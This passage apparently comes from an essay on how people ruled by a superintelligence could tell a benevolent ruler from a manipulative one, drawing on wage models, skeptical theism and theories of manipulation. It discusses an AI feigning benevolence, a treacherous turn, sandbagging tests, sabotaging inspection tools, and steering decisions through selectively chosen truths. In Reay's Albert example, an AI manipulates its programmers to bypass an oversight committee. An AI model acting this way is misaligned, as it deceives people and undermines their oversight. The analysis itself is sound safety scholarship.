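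Several economic models suggest that human labour could lose its value in this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's estimate that human wages have a 33% chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages fall sharply before machines can do every task, because past a certain level of automation an extra worker is worth no more than extra capital. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) also predicts that wages may collapse, but it partly assumes this result. In its wage equation, human wages rise as AI labour increases, and collapse only once AI labour replaces people instead of complementing them.

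*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists work that people might still do, including checking what AIs produce and deciding what AIs should aim for, but calls the human advantage "strictly provisional". A keeper would have little use for either, because it doesn't want people to check its work and it already has an aim.

These models describe market economies, not life under a superintelligent ruler, and nobody can yet test the assumptions behind the percentages. But if human labour becomes worth less than its upkeep, Thompson's monopolist loses its reason to be mild, and the argument from absent motive becomes stronger. Good treatment would then be evidence against a keeper that depends on human labour, but only if people knew their work was worthless, and a ruler could hide this by giving them jobs that only looked useful.

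### Other motives for mild rule

A keeper might treat people well to avoid disorder. Even people who can't overthrow it could sabotage machines or need constant supervision, and contented people would give it less trouble. But a ruler strong enough to be safe from revolt could probably prevent sabotage with little effort too, so this would be a reason to treat people well only if doing so took even less effort.

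The keeper may also be unsure that its power is real, and suspect that something stronger is testing how it behaves when it seems to answer to no one. Suppose it thinks the chance of this is one in a million, and that it would lose everything if it failed. If mistreating people would gain it a billionth of its resources, the expected loss is a thousand times the gain. In the game, r then stays above zero after the handover. The AI's likeliest testers are the humans who made it, and they would want it to treat people well, so it has less reason to fear a tester that would punish it for wasting resources on people.

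A keeper might also have promised other AIs or governments that it would protect people in return for their help, and might still need those partners. Yoder notes that allies may punish a state for breaking a promise to cooperate with a third party, because the breach makes them doubt its promises to them. The bargain would restrain the keeper only if its partners were strong enough to punish it, able to see how it treated people, and willing to act. This restraint would not apply to Consensus-1 in AI 2027, which had no rivals left.

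All these motives are speculative, and listing them doesn't make any of them likely. But a keeper needs only one sufficient motive to treat people well. Suppose that useful labour, disorder, a possible test and a bargain each have the same chance of being sufficient, independent of the others, and that a steward always treats people well. The table shows how much good treatment after the handover should then raise someone's belief that the ruler is a steward, if that belief began at 50%.

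| Chance that each motive is sufficient | Chance that at least one is | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 13 | 93% |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 30% | 76% | 1.3 | 57% |

The percentages are illustrative, and they leave out the distorting keeper, which may want healthy, happy-looking people anyway. If a fifth of keepers are like this, the likelihood ratio is at most 5, even if none of the other motives exists. If each of the four motives also has a 10% chance of being enough to make the remaining keepers pretend, the ratio is about 2.1, which raises belief in a steward from 50% to 68%.

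A ruler that cannot be removed has less reason to pretend, so good treatment is more informative after the handover than before it. Still, on guesses like these, the evidence is moderate. Further good years add little because they are like repeated tests of the same kind.

### Acts that would cost a keeper more

If ordinary kindness is too easy to imitate, people could look for conduct from which a manipulative keeper would lose more than it gained. Yoder explains that a credible signal has to disadvantage a dishonest sender, though not necessarily an honest one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, similarly finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy players would.

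Yoder distinguishes *tying hands*, which harms a sender only if it breaks its commitment, from *sinking costs*, which harms the sender immediately whether or not it is honest. He argues that the main ways states can reassure each other involve sunk costs. These costs can discourage honest states from sending strong signals, which makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass as honest.

#### Giving up a power it could keep

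A ruler might give people control of its power stations or a working off switch. A keeper would risk losing everything by doing so, while a steward might accept that risk. But a refusal would be only weak evidence of a keeper, because a steward could also refuse for fear that people would misuse the switch or that a worse AI would seize it.

A patient keeper could imitate a steward who gives up power by surrendering only powers it didn't need or by secretly keeping a way to take them back. It might even benefit from openly limiting itself. Thompson suggests that his monopolist could gain by committing to a fixed tax schedule, due process or a cap on its share, because people would then produce more. But Olson points out that no court can enforce an autocrat's promise, since an autocrat is by definition a ruler no judge can overrule. Giving up a power is strong evidence of benevolence only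 if the ruler can't take it back, and that would partly reverse the handover of power to the ruler.

#### Accepting a costly refusal

Suppose the ruler wants to dismantle a mountain range for its metal, people refuse, and it gives way. This conflict might not expose a manipulative keeper, which could also give way and carry out the project later. If it values each year only 0.01% less than the year before, a ten-year delay reduces the project's value to it by about 0.1%. The same patience that makes Thompson's monopolist mild would therefore let a keeper imitate a steward while giving up little.

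People might not know how much the ruler wanted the mountains, either. Yoder describes a related problem between states: one often can't tell which issue lies behind another's cooperation, or how much that cooperation reveals about its wider goals. A ruler could make a trivial concession look painful. Its acceptance of a refusal would be better evidence if the refusal were permanent and took away a large part of everything it had, so it also matters how the ruler uses its surplus resources. It might give up much less by allowing protests or elections, especially if it could influence what people asked for.

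#### Equipping people to check it

The ruler might also teach people to examine its internal workings and help them build instruments it didn't control. For a steward, this would be an almost pure case of tying hands, because accurate inspection would harm only a ruler with something to hide.

A patient keeper could teach people a science with one important gap and wait several generations for them to trust it. It could also give them excellent instruments for measuring everything except its aims. Or it might not mind being discovered, since nobody could remove it, and then its willingness to be inspected would not show that it was a steward. But a keeper that did not mind discovery would have no reason to sabotage the instruments, so people could use them to find out what it was. People could learn from the instruments regardless of why the ruler provided them, as long as they could confirm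 without its help that the instruments worked.

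## Skeptical theism and the problem of evil as precedents

A superintelligent ruler would probably do some things that no human could explain. If it flooded a valley or withheld a medicine, people would have to decide whether this was evidence of bad aims or only of their ignorance. Philosophers of religion have long argued about a similar question, because many believers hold that a perfectly good and far wiser being governs a world full of suffering.

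### Rowe's fawn

In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. Its pain doesn't follow from any free choice it made and doesn't improve its character, so the usual explanations of why God allows suffering don't seem to apply. Rowe was defending the *evidential problem of evil*, the argument that suffering makes God's existence improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives a version with two premises:

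1. If God exists, God permits an evil only when permitting it is necessary for some outweighing good, such as preventing something worse.
2. For at least one evil, permitting it is not necessary for any outweighing good.

Rowe argues from two premises, that God would permit an evil only if some good justified permitting it, and that some evils have no such justification. If both are true, God does not exist. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Nobody can check every possible good, so Rowe reasons from "we can see no good that would justify this" to "there probably is none". Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, calls an evil *inscrutable* if we can see nothing that would justify God in permitting it, and *gratuitous* if nothing would. Philosophers call the step from inscrutable to gratuitous a *noseeum inference*, after a biting insect that is usually too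 small to see.

People under a superintelligence might reason the same way about both harms and benefits. They might conclude that there was no good reason for the flooded valley, or no sinister purpose behind free hospitals, because they could not think of one.

### When failing to see a reason is evidence

*Skeptical theism* is the view that humans know too little to infer from an apparently pointless evil that God has no good reason for it. Stephen Wykstra started the modern debate in 1984 with a condition he called CORNEA, short for Condition On ReasoNable Epistemic Access. In a simple version, evidence makes a belief reasonable only if we can reasonably think the evidence would probably have been different if the belief were false. Suppose a doctor drops a needle, looks at it and concludes that it is free of bacteria. His belief is unreasonable because a contaminated needle would have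 looked the same.

Wykstra compared the gap between God's wisdom and ours to the gap between an adult's and a one-month-old infant's. If God had a good reason for letting the fawn die, we probably wouldn't see it, so our failure to see one is weak evidence that there was none.

The better people are at recognising reasons that would justify a harm, the more their failure to find one suggests that none exists. Suppose, for illustration, that they could recognise only 5% of such reasons. They would find nothing 95% of the time if a reason existed, and every time if none did, so their failure would be only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely without a reason as with one. If they could recognise 90% of such reasons, their failure would be ten times as likely without a reason, and an unexplained harm would be strong evidence that nothing justified it.

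Justin McBrayer objected that CORNEA would forbid ordinary inductive reasoning. If a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, her parents can reasonably expect her to sleep today. But her record would be the same even if today were going to be an exception. Wykstra and Perrine, in *Foundations of skeptical theism*, restate CORNEA in terms of probabilities and argue that this answers the objection. Like the child's naps, a ruler's fifty years of good conduct would look the same even if it turned against people today, but they can still be some evidence that it won't.

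Rowe also tried treating the goods we know of as a sample. None of them would justify the fawn's death, so probably no good at all would. Michael Bergmann replied that we have no good reason to think any of the following:

- The possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods.
- The possible evils we know of are representative of all possible evils.
- The connections we know of between goods and the permission of evils are representative of all such connections.

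Bergmann claims only that we can't tell whether our sample is misleading. His claim about connections allows for cases in which we know the good but can't see how the evil serves it. A chess novice knows that a grandmaster wants to win, yet may not see how a particular move helps. Similarly, people could know that a steward wanted them to be healthy without understanding why it had closed a hospital.

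Rowe found a weakness in the comparison with infants. A loving parent who puts a child through surgery the child can't understand stays to comfort the child, but many people suffer without any sign of God's presence. Skeptical theists answer that God's silence may also serve a good we don't know about.

This answer is less convincing for a superintelligence. Unlike infants, adults share a language with their ruler, and the ruler is exceptionally good at explaining. A steward would usually want to explain a harm if it could, so prolonged silence would be some evidence that the ruler is not a steward. But an explanation would be only weak evidence that it is one, since a keeper could invent a convincing explanation.

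Perrine and Wykstra argue that unexplained evils count against a God who always explains himself, but not against one who seldom does. Once people have ruled out a God who always explains, more evils of the same kind add little, so many weak pieces of evidence may not add up to a strong case. Similarly, the first few mysterious harms under a superintelligence would rule out a steward that explained everything, and people would then have to ask how plausible a secretive steward was to begin with.

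### Divine lies

If we can't tell what would justify God in permitting suffering, perhaps we also can't tell what would justify God in lying to us. Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, argues that this reasoning is at least as plausible as the skeptical theists' own reply to the problem of evil. Believers then couldn't trust any claim that rested only on God's word, such as a promise of life after death.

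The philosopher Stephen Law extends the worry to the senses and memory, since God might have an unknown reason to deceive us about the physical world or the past. Skeptical theists can't reply that such a reason is improbable. Law (2014) describes them as holding that we can't assign any probability to the claim that an evil has no justifying reason, "neither high, nor low, nor middling." He thinks we would be equally ignorant about God's reasons for lying.

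Segal (2011), in *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, replies that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the one skeptical theists use, so they can reject his without giving up their own. Bergmann replies that people can know about the physical world without first ruling out divine deception. On some theories of perception, for example, we may trust our senses until we have evidence that they mislead us. Bergmann's reply helps less with things that people can learn only from God.

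According to Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response* (2013), skeptical theists accept that their view rules out one way to justify belief in God's goodness but argue that other ways remain. These presumably include revelation, which Wielenberg's objection threatens. People who had given up judging their ruler by its conduct would face the same problem if they relied on what it told them instead.

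Wielenberg has since accepted that modest claims like Bergmann's don't make God's word unreliable. His revised argument for doubting it combines two claims. The first is that the world contains so many inscrutable evils that, if God exists, we must have little understanding of why God does anything. The second is that the Christian God has a record of deceiving people about the future. In the Gospel of Matthew, for example, Jesus tells his disciples that their generation will live to see the end of the age. Many Christians read the passage differently, so this second claim is disputed.

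Wielenberg thinks that past divine lies and our ignorance of God's reasons undermine our trust in God more together than either would alone. If we understood why God had lied before, we could judge whether the same reason applied now. If God were mysterious but had never lied, we might infer from his record that he was truthful. Wielenberg compares a God who has lied for mysterious reasons to a waiter who has poisoned and deceived other customers for reasons we can't understand. We could no longer presume that the waiter would bring us safe coffee or tell us the truth about it.

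This gives a steward a strong reason never to lie, even kindly. After one known lie, people who couldn't follow its reasons could no longer tell which of its statements were true, including those about its own aims. The lie wouldn't prove that it was a keeper, since Tegmark's kind protector god also deceives people by hiding. A ruler with no known lies would be more believable, provided people had some way of detecting its lies.

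### Moral paralysis

Critics also argue that skeptical theism makes it impossible to decide how to act. Danaher describes someone who finds a small child in the woods, tied to a tree, bleeding and close to death. Most people would help at once. But a skeptical theist believes that God may have an unknown reason for allowing the child to suffer, so for all she knows, helping would prevent some greater good. Scott Sehon concludes that she "should have no confidence in her moral judgments". Critics who make this argument want her to help the child and give up the view that seems to lead her to walk away.

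Some skeptical theists reply that God has commanded people to relieve suffering. This reply depends on people knowing what God has commanded, which Wielenberg's objection puts in doubt. People under a superintelligence could not safely rely on such a reply, because a keeper could command them to leave a harm alone.

David Anderson instead distinguishes between a good that requires suffering and one that requires only that God not prevent suffering. A parent may let a child neglect her homework so that she learns responsibility, without needing her to get a bad mark. God may likewise leave people free to rescue the child in the woods, and the good is still achieved if they do. A steward could have a similar reason not to solve every problem itself.

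Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that skeptical theism doesn't cause the paralysis. If our duties depend on every consequence of our actions, nobody knows their duties, whatever they think about God. But if they depend on facts we can know, such as a child's pain, we can know that we should help. This reply works equally well under a superintelligence, since people could help an injured neighbour without first deciding whether their ruler was a steward.

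### Law's evil god

In *The evil-god challenge*, Law (2010) asks theists why it is significantly more reasonable to believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good god than in one who is perfectly evil. Most people dismiss an evil god because the world contains too much love, laughter and kindness. Law calls this the *problem of good*, and asks why the world's suffering doesn't rule out a good god in the same way.

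In an interview for *Philosophers on God* (2024), Law shows how the usual defences of a good god could also be used for an evil one. Theists say that God allows wrongdoing because free will makes real virtue possible, but an evil god could allow virtue because free will makes real wickedness possible. Where theists say that hardship builds character, an evil god could give people healthy bodies so that they suffer when age ruins them, and children to love so that they grieve when the children die. Skeptical theism also works in reverse, because an evil god might have reasons beyond our understanding for the good things we see.

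Law expects readers to find these excuses for why an evil god would allow good things ridiculous, and asks theists why their own excuses are better. But some of them would be ordinary explanations of a superintelligence's behavior. A keeper that needed workers would have an obvious reason to provide hospitals.

One reply to Law, in an article on the website Strange Notions, appeals to the classical view that evil is only the absence of good, which would make good and evil asymmetrical. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge: extended and defended*, argues that a believer in an evil god could parody this view too. William Lane Craig replies to Law that Christians don't infer God's goodness from the world, because being good is part of what "God" means. Law answers that he never said they did. He only asks why observed evil can't count against a good god if observed good counts against an evil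 one. Craig's reply wouldn't apply to a superintelligence anyway, because nothing in the meaning of that word implies goodness.

Hendricks (2018) argues in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* that the problem of good fails, so Law has no basis for calling belief in an evil god unreasonable. If Hendricks is right, theists escape the challenge but must admit that the good in the world does not rule out an evil god. That would be a problem for people trying to judge a ruler by the benefits it provides.

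Law thinks we can reasonably reject both a good god and an evil one. People ruled by a superintelligence can't do the same, because they know that their ruler exists. If they rule out a steward, they are left with some kind of keeper.

He also suggests that religious miracles fit an evil god better than a good one. An evil god might perform real miracles for different groups and teach them incompatible religions, so that each group felt certain of its own and fought the others. A good god would surely not cause such confusion. If a superintelligence gave different groups incompatible accounts of its plans, they could discover this by comparing the accounts, unless it also controlled how they communicated.

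### Doubting harms, benefits or both

People who doubt that they can understand a superintelligent ruler's reasons could excuse its harms, because a steward might have good reasons they can't grasp. The same doubt could also lead them to discount its benefits, because a keeper might have bad reasons for providing them.

Suppose people see three benefits, each twice as likely under a steward as under a keeper, and three harms, each four times as likely under a keeper. Suppose also that these six observations are independent. The table shows how confident two people end up that the ruler is a steward if one starts at 80% and the other at 20%.

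| Treatment of the evidence | Starts at 80% | Starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Counts benefits and harms | 33% | 3% |
| Counts neither | 80% | 20% |
| Counts benefits, excuses harms | 97% | 67% |
| Counts harms, discounts benefits | 6% | 0.4% |

Someone who doubts both the evidence for benevolence and the evidence against it has no reason to change their initial view. A skeptic who can't assign any probabilities can't calculate a likelihood ratio, but they have no more reason to change their mind than if the ratio were 1. Skeptical theists are consistent in this way when they accept that the world's goods don't establish God's goodness.

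Doubting only one kind of evidence can make the matter seem settled. After the same six events, the person who starts at 80% becomes 97% confident in a steward if they excuse every harm, while the person who starts at 20% becomes almost certain of a keeper if they discount every benefit. If they chose what to doubt because of what they already believed, the evidence has only strengthened that belief.

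People might do better to compare the overall pattern of benefits and harms with what each kind of ruler would produce. Paul Draper, developing an argument of David Hume's, compares theism with the hypothesis that neither a benevolent nor a malevolent creator is responsible for life on Earth. Pleasure and pain seem mostly to steer animals towards behaviour that helps them survive and reproduce. Draper argues that we should expect this if no creator cared about us either way. A good God would presumably also use pleasure and pain for moral or religious purposes, such as rewarding virtue.

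Similarly, if people's comfort under a superintelligence closely followed their usefulness to it, a dependent keeper would explain the pattern better than a steward. Someone could reply that a steward might have unknown reasons for distributing comfort this way. Perrine makes a similar reply to Draper, arguing that if God's reasons are often beyond us, theism doesn't predict the distribution of pleasure and pain precisely enough to be compared with a rival hypothesis. But if we can't predict how a steward would distribute comfort, then a fair distribution isn't evidence for a steward either.

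### Danaher's dilemma

In 2015, Danaher argued that Nick Bostrom had objected to testing AI in the same way that skeptical theists object to Rowe. Critics of Bostrom's warnings proposed keeping an AI in a closed simulation, testing it repeatedly, and releasing it once it had behaved well for long enough. They inferred that the AI was benevolent because it seemed so, much as Rowe infers that an evil is pointless because it seems so. Bostrom answered that the AI might be preparing a treacherous turn. Like Wykstra, he rejects the inference by pointing to the gap between human minds and a far greater one.

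Danaher thinks Bostrom probably does intend such a general doubt. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. An AI might deliberately fail tests to seem weaker than it is, or hide its plans from programmers who inspect its code. Danaher observes that, if so, existing machines such as Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-winning computer Watson could already be doing this.

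He develops this into two opposing arguments. His *reductio*, an argument that rejects an idea because it leads to absurdity, goes as follows:

1. We should abandon or revise any idea that commits us to absurd beliefs.
2. The treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.
3. So we should abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn.

Danaher supports the second premise by noting that engineers routinely and successfully predict how machines will behave from their past behavior, and that stopping seems absurd. Doubting such predictions also resembles Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in everyday life. If the reductio succeeds, careful testing is still useful, though AI may still be dangerous.

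His *a fortiori* argument (Latin for "all the more so") is that if we accept Bostrom's doubt, and really have no idea which plans a superintelligence might consider or how likely they are, we should worry even more than Bostrom does. We should then stop all AI research and hope that no machine has already turned against us. Pointing to the benefits of AI doesn't help, because something that benefits us now could still be part of a plan that harms us later. The same would be true of anything a superintelligent ruler gave its people.

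Danaher doesn't say which argument is correct. He asks how plausible a scenario must be before we should act on it, and leaves the answer to others.

The reductio looks weaker than it did in 2015. It was reasonable then to dismiss the idea of Watson biding its time, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that current AI systems already show the building blocks of a treacherous turn. The comparison with Hume also overlooks that an agent, unlike the sun, may gain by deceiving us. Not knowing how likely a disaster is doesn't make it likely, so the a fortiori argument needs a further premise about how much risk is acceptable when the probability is unknown and the loss could be total.

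Danaher grants several differences between the two debates. God is supposed to be the most intelligent and powerful being possible, while a superintelligence would only be far more intelligent and powerful than humans. Skeptical theists doubt an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom doubts one from apparent good. Belief in God also affects almost everything else a person believes, but suspicion of AI need only affect how people deal with it.

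Another difference is that God is supposed to have created and sustained everything, so everything we experience should be evidence of God's intentions. An AI's behaviour in a closed test gives us much less evidence of the AI's intentions, which Danaher takes to favour the a fortiori argument. A ruling superintelligence would fall somewhere in between. Its decisions would affect most of public life, so people could observe far more than in a laboratory test, but it would also have more control over what they saw.

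*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) asks whether AI could overcome the human limits that skeptical theists appeal to, and argues that this would ultimately make no difference to the problem of evil. People ruled by a superintelligence might similarly hope to use a weaker AI to explain its decisions, but they would need a reason to trust the weaker AI.

### A ruler with a history

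Danaher notes that a superintelligence's power would have limits. A steward might let someone die because it had run out of medicine. An all-powerful God can't have that excuse, so theists have to find a good that makes each evil unavoidable. An unexplained death is therefore weaker evidence against a steward than the fawn's death in Rowe's example is against God. But people can investigate an excuse like the steward's, for instance by checking whether the medicine was in fact scarce.

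Because its power is limited, a superintelligence would also find it harder than an all-powerful god to deceive people. Such a god could change every memory and written record at once. A superintelligence would have to work through machines, people and materials, and might miss some records, such as a diary in someone's attic. People could also compare life under the superintelligence with life before it, whereas theists have no earlier world without God to use for comparison.

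A superintelligence also has developers, who would have had their own purposes and might have left notes on what they wanted it to do, what they rewarded during training and which faults they found. Its computations happen in physical hardware that people might be able to inspect, whereas nobody can inspect God's mind.

Such evidence matters most to a consistent skeptic, who learns nothing from the good or harm the ruler does and so depends entirely on their starting belief. Theists and atheists have no agreed way to choose a starting probability for a good god, but people judging a superintelligence could begin with its origins. For example, if its developers had trained ten earlier systems by the same method and found hidden aims in four of them, it would be hard to justify starting out 99% confident that the ruler was a steward. The earlier systems might be a poor guide to a much more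 capable one. A keeper could also have altered the records, so copies that people had made before the handover and kept out of its reach would be more trustworthy than any it supplied.

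## When influence by a far smarter mind is manipulation

By definition, a keeper shapes what people believe about it, so people might hope to expose one by detecting its manipulation. They would first need to know what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that. There is also an argument that any superintelligence, even a benevolent one, manipulates people whenever it talks to them. If that is right, people would learn nothing about their ruler's aims by discovering that it manipulates them.

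### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Some think a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason. A subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink would be a clear case, if such advertisements worked as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this account, taken strictly, misses guilt trips, whose victims are thinking the whole time. A looser version, which counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does and even dressing up for an interview.

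In 2025, Massimo Renzo proposed an account of manipulation that doesn't require bypassing people's reasoning. On his account, a manipulator uses people's ability to reason to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. This fits a superintelligence better, since it would hardly need to bypass the reasoning of people it could out-argue. But philosophers mean several things by "reasons", including what is actually good for someone and what that person cares about, and the account is hard to apply until we know which meaning is intended.

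Robert Noggle treated manipulation as trickery in 1996. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago causes both failings in Othello, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't trick anyone. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that the account is hard to apply to AI, because trickery requires an intention and people dispute whether AI systems have intentions. That seems a smaller problem for a superintelligent ruler, which must be able to plan in order to rule.

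Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. This account doesn't cover misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone. In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both by saying that a manipulator induces a mistake, and that giving in to pressure is the mistake of acting against your own better judgement. Many people might behave like the patient under a ruler that nobody could remove, even if it never threatened them.

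*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The requirement that the influence be hidden helps explain why framing can be manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die, and they may not notice that the wording influenced them. The definition has trouble explaining why guilt trips are manipulative, since the victim usually notices them. A superintelligence would do badly by this standard, because people couldn't easily notice much of its influence on them.

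Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on a strict definition of manipulation. He thinks we call influence manipulation when it resembles operating a person like a mechanism, and that this resemblance is a matter of degree. It grows when the influencer exploits psychological weaknesses or conceals what they are doing. Cohen thinks most manipulation is harmless, as when someone soothes another person's insecurities to make a conversation easier.

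### Definitions for AI systems

Researchers have proposed four criteria for manipulation by AI: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) discuss the first three in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective, even if it doesn't think like a human. Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Franklin and colleagues regard covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it sometimes backfires.

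A recommender system that makes its users more predictable in order to keep them on a platform could meet these criteria. The harm criterion is harder to apply. If manipulation must leave people worse off, a ruler that secretly steered everyone away from cigarettes would not be manipulating them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) avoids this result by counting "process harm", the harm that deception does to people's decision-making even when the outcome is good.

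Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation without referring to the AI's mind. He calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the relevant information and had enough time to think. This definition covers a news channel that constantly reports real crimes by one group to suggest that the group is unusually criminal. It also covers an honest explanation that happens to confuse someone, which most people wouldn't call manipulation. Tarsney accepts a broad definition because he wants stricter standards for AI than for humans.

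His examples of misleading truths include the Delphic oracle's prophecy that King Croesus would destroy a great empire if he went to war with Persia. Croesus went to war, and the empire he destroyed was his own. A ruler who has never been caught lying could therefore have misled people for decades.

### The argument from foresight

Suppose a woman with a slow-growing tumour asks the ruler what an operation would do for her. In this invented example, 90 in 100 people like her are alive five years after the operation, and 3 of the 10 deaths happen during the operation itself. Without it, 80 in 100 are alive after five years. The operation works just as well a year later, and most such tumours don't grow in that time. The ruler could give any of these answers:

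| Accurate answer | Her decision |
|---|---|
| "It halves your risk of dying in the next five years." | Has the operation now |
| "Three in a hundred die during it, and eighty in a hundred live five years without it." | Refuses it |
| "It works just as well in a year, and most tumours like yours won't grow before then." | Waits a year |

Each answer is true and gives her a reason for what she does. But if the ruler knows her well enough to predict what she would decide after each answer, then by choosing an answer it also chooses her decision. It can't avoid this by giving her all the facts, because it still has to choose their order and can predict what she would do after hearing them in each order.

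The general argument goes as follows:

1. Before a superintelligence speaks, it can predict how a listener will respond to each thing it might say.
2. It has to say one of these things or stay silent, and it can predict the response to silence too.
3. So in choosing what to say, it chooses the response.
4. Choosing someone's response in this way is manipulation.
5. So a superintelligence manipulates everyone it speaks to.

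The claim about prediction is too strong if it covers a whole life. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that in chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny uncertainties grow until long-range forecasts become useless. But a conversation is short, and a ruler could correct its mistakes as it went. The more doubtful claim is that choosing a response in this way is always manipulation.

### Foresight in doctors and parents

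One reply is that foreseeing a decision is different from controlling it. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* argues that your decisions are still yours if something simulates your behaviour, but not if it subtly turns you into someone else. This is right when the ruler only predicts. If the woman had resolved years ago never to have surgery, she would refuse whichever of the three answers she heard, and the ruler would foresee her refusal without controlling it. But if her decision depends on the answer, the ruler has some control over it, because the ruler picks the answer.

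Teachers, doctors and parents also foresee how people will respond. A teacher may choose the example most likely to make a pupil understand fractions, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. So choosing words for their predictable effect isn't always manipulative.

The comparison is less reassuring about a superintelligence. Tarsney notes that people have roughly equal abilities, which limits how far they can exploit each other, and that they understand human psychology well enough to discount a salesman's exaggerations. A superintelligence could also consider many more answers to find one that worked. Suppose each accurate answer has an independent 1% chance of making the woman refuse the operation. A doctor who considers 3 answers has about a 3% chance of finding one that does, while a superintelligence that considers 500 has about a 99% chance.

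The ruler can manipulate people even though it can't avoid influencing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into other passengers. He uses the crush to bump a rival out of the door, so that the rival is late for a job interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Similarly, the ruler has to give the woman some answer, but we still need a way to tell whether it has manipulated her.

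### Whether the influence tracks reasons

Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Michael Klenk thinks negligence is enough, so a manipulator need only disregard whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. On both views, whether the ruler manipulated someone depends on why it gave its answer. Suppose it told the woman she could wait. If it said so because waiting suited her, and would have answered differently had her tumour been growing fast, its answer tracked her reasons. If it said so because it wanted the operating theatre for something else, it manipulated her.

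The ruler can't pass this test by changing what she thinks afterwards, because the test concerns how the ruler chose its words. But it could hide a failure, since a single conversation would look the same whether it passed or failed. People would have to compare many conversations. If they had their own measurements of a thousand tumours, they could check whether the ruler's answers varied with the tumours or with the number of free beds.

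Even this check could miss a slower influence. Suppose the ruler had spent thirty years teaching people that a long recovery is undignified. Many patients would then have a reason of their own to refuse the operation, and an answer that dwelt on recovery would fit that reason. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation perverts the way a person "reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", which would cover those thirty years of teaching. Writers on free will also use the word "manipulation" for the extreme case, in which someone programs nearly all of another person's mental states. People would have to look for such influence in the history of their values, since the individual answers wouldn't show it.

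### Whether the influence would survive disclosure

Alan Strudler suggested in 2005 that someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour only because they are unaware of it. Another possible test is therefore to tell people how an influence works and see whether it still changes their behaviour.

Douglas Reay's forum post *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* describes an AI called Albert that wants its programmers to let it improve itself faster because a rival AI will soon overtake it. Albert prepares accurate, neutral slides, but predicts that the programmers will respond by following their contract and consulting an oversight committee. It then prepares slides that echo horror films the programmers have seen and exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth, and predicts that these will persuade them to agree at once. If Albert explained how it had made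 each set, the second would probably stop working, while the neutral slides would have the same effect as before.

Disclosure is an imperfect test of manipulation, even between humans. Nagging passes because it can work on people who know what is happening. A well-meaning surgeon who says "90% survive" to calm a frightened patient may fail.

A superintelligence could pass the test by choosing its disclosure carefully. It can predict the effect of whatever it says about its methods, so it can look for wording that leaves the original influence intact. It might tell the woman, truthfully, that it picked the answer she would find easiest to follow, and she might trust it more. If she asked how it had chosen that explanation, it could choose its reply the same way.

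Questioning the ruler has a similar weakness. Evans and colleagues propose that users ask a truthful AI questions such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. Tarsney replies that a capable AI might discourage people from asking the right questions, or give misleading answers without saying anything plainly false.

People would therefore need disclosures from someone other than the ruler. For present-day AI, Tarsney recommends that anyone who publishes AI-generated content reveal the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. He also recommends defensive systems, without goals of their own, that add missing context to an AI's output, and argues that these could give some protection even against more powerful AI agents. With such tools, people could show half the patients only the ruler's answer and the other half also the answers it had considered and rejected.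 If the same share of both groups refused the operation, the ruler's influence probably didn't depend on hiding the alternatives. But this experiment requires a record that the ruler can't edit, which would be hard to secure after the handover.

### Whether people would endorse it on reflection

Tarsney designed his semi-ideal conditions so that researchers could approximate them and see what people chose. Regret is a rougher check. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They are concerned with whether deference leads to such distortions, and accept that some deference is reasonable, such as that of children to their parents.

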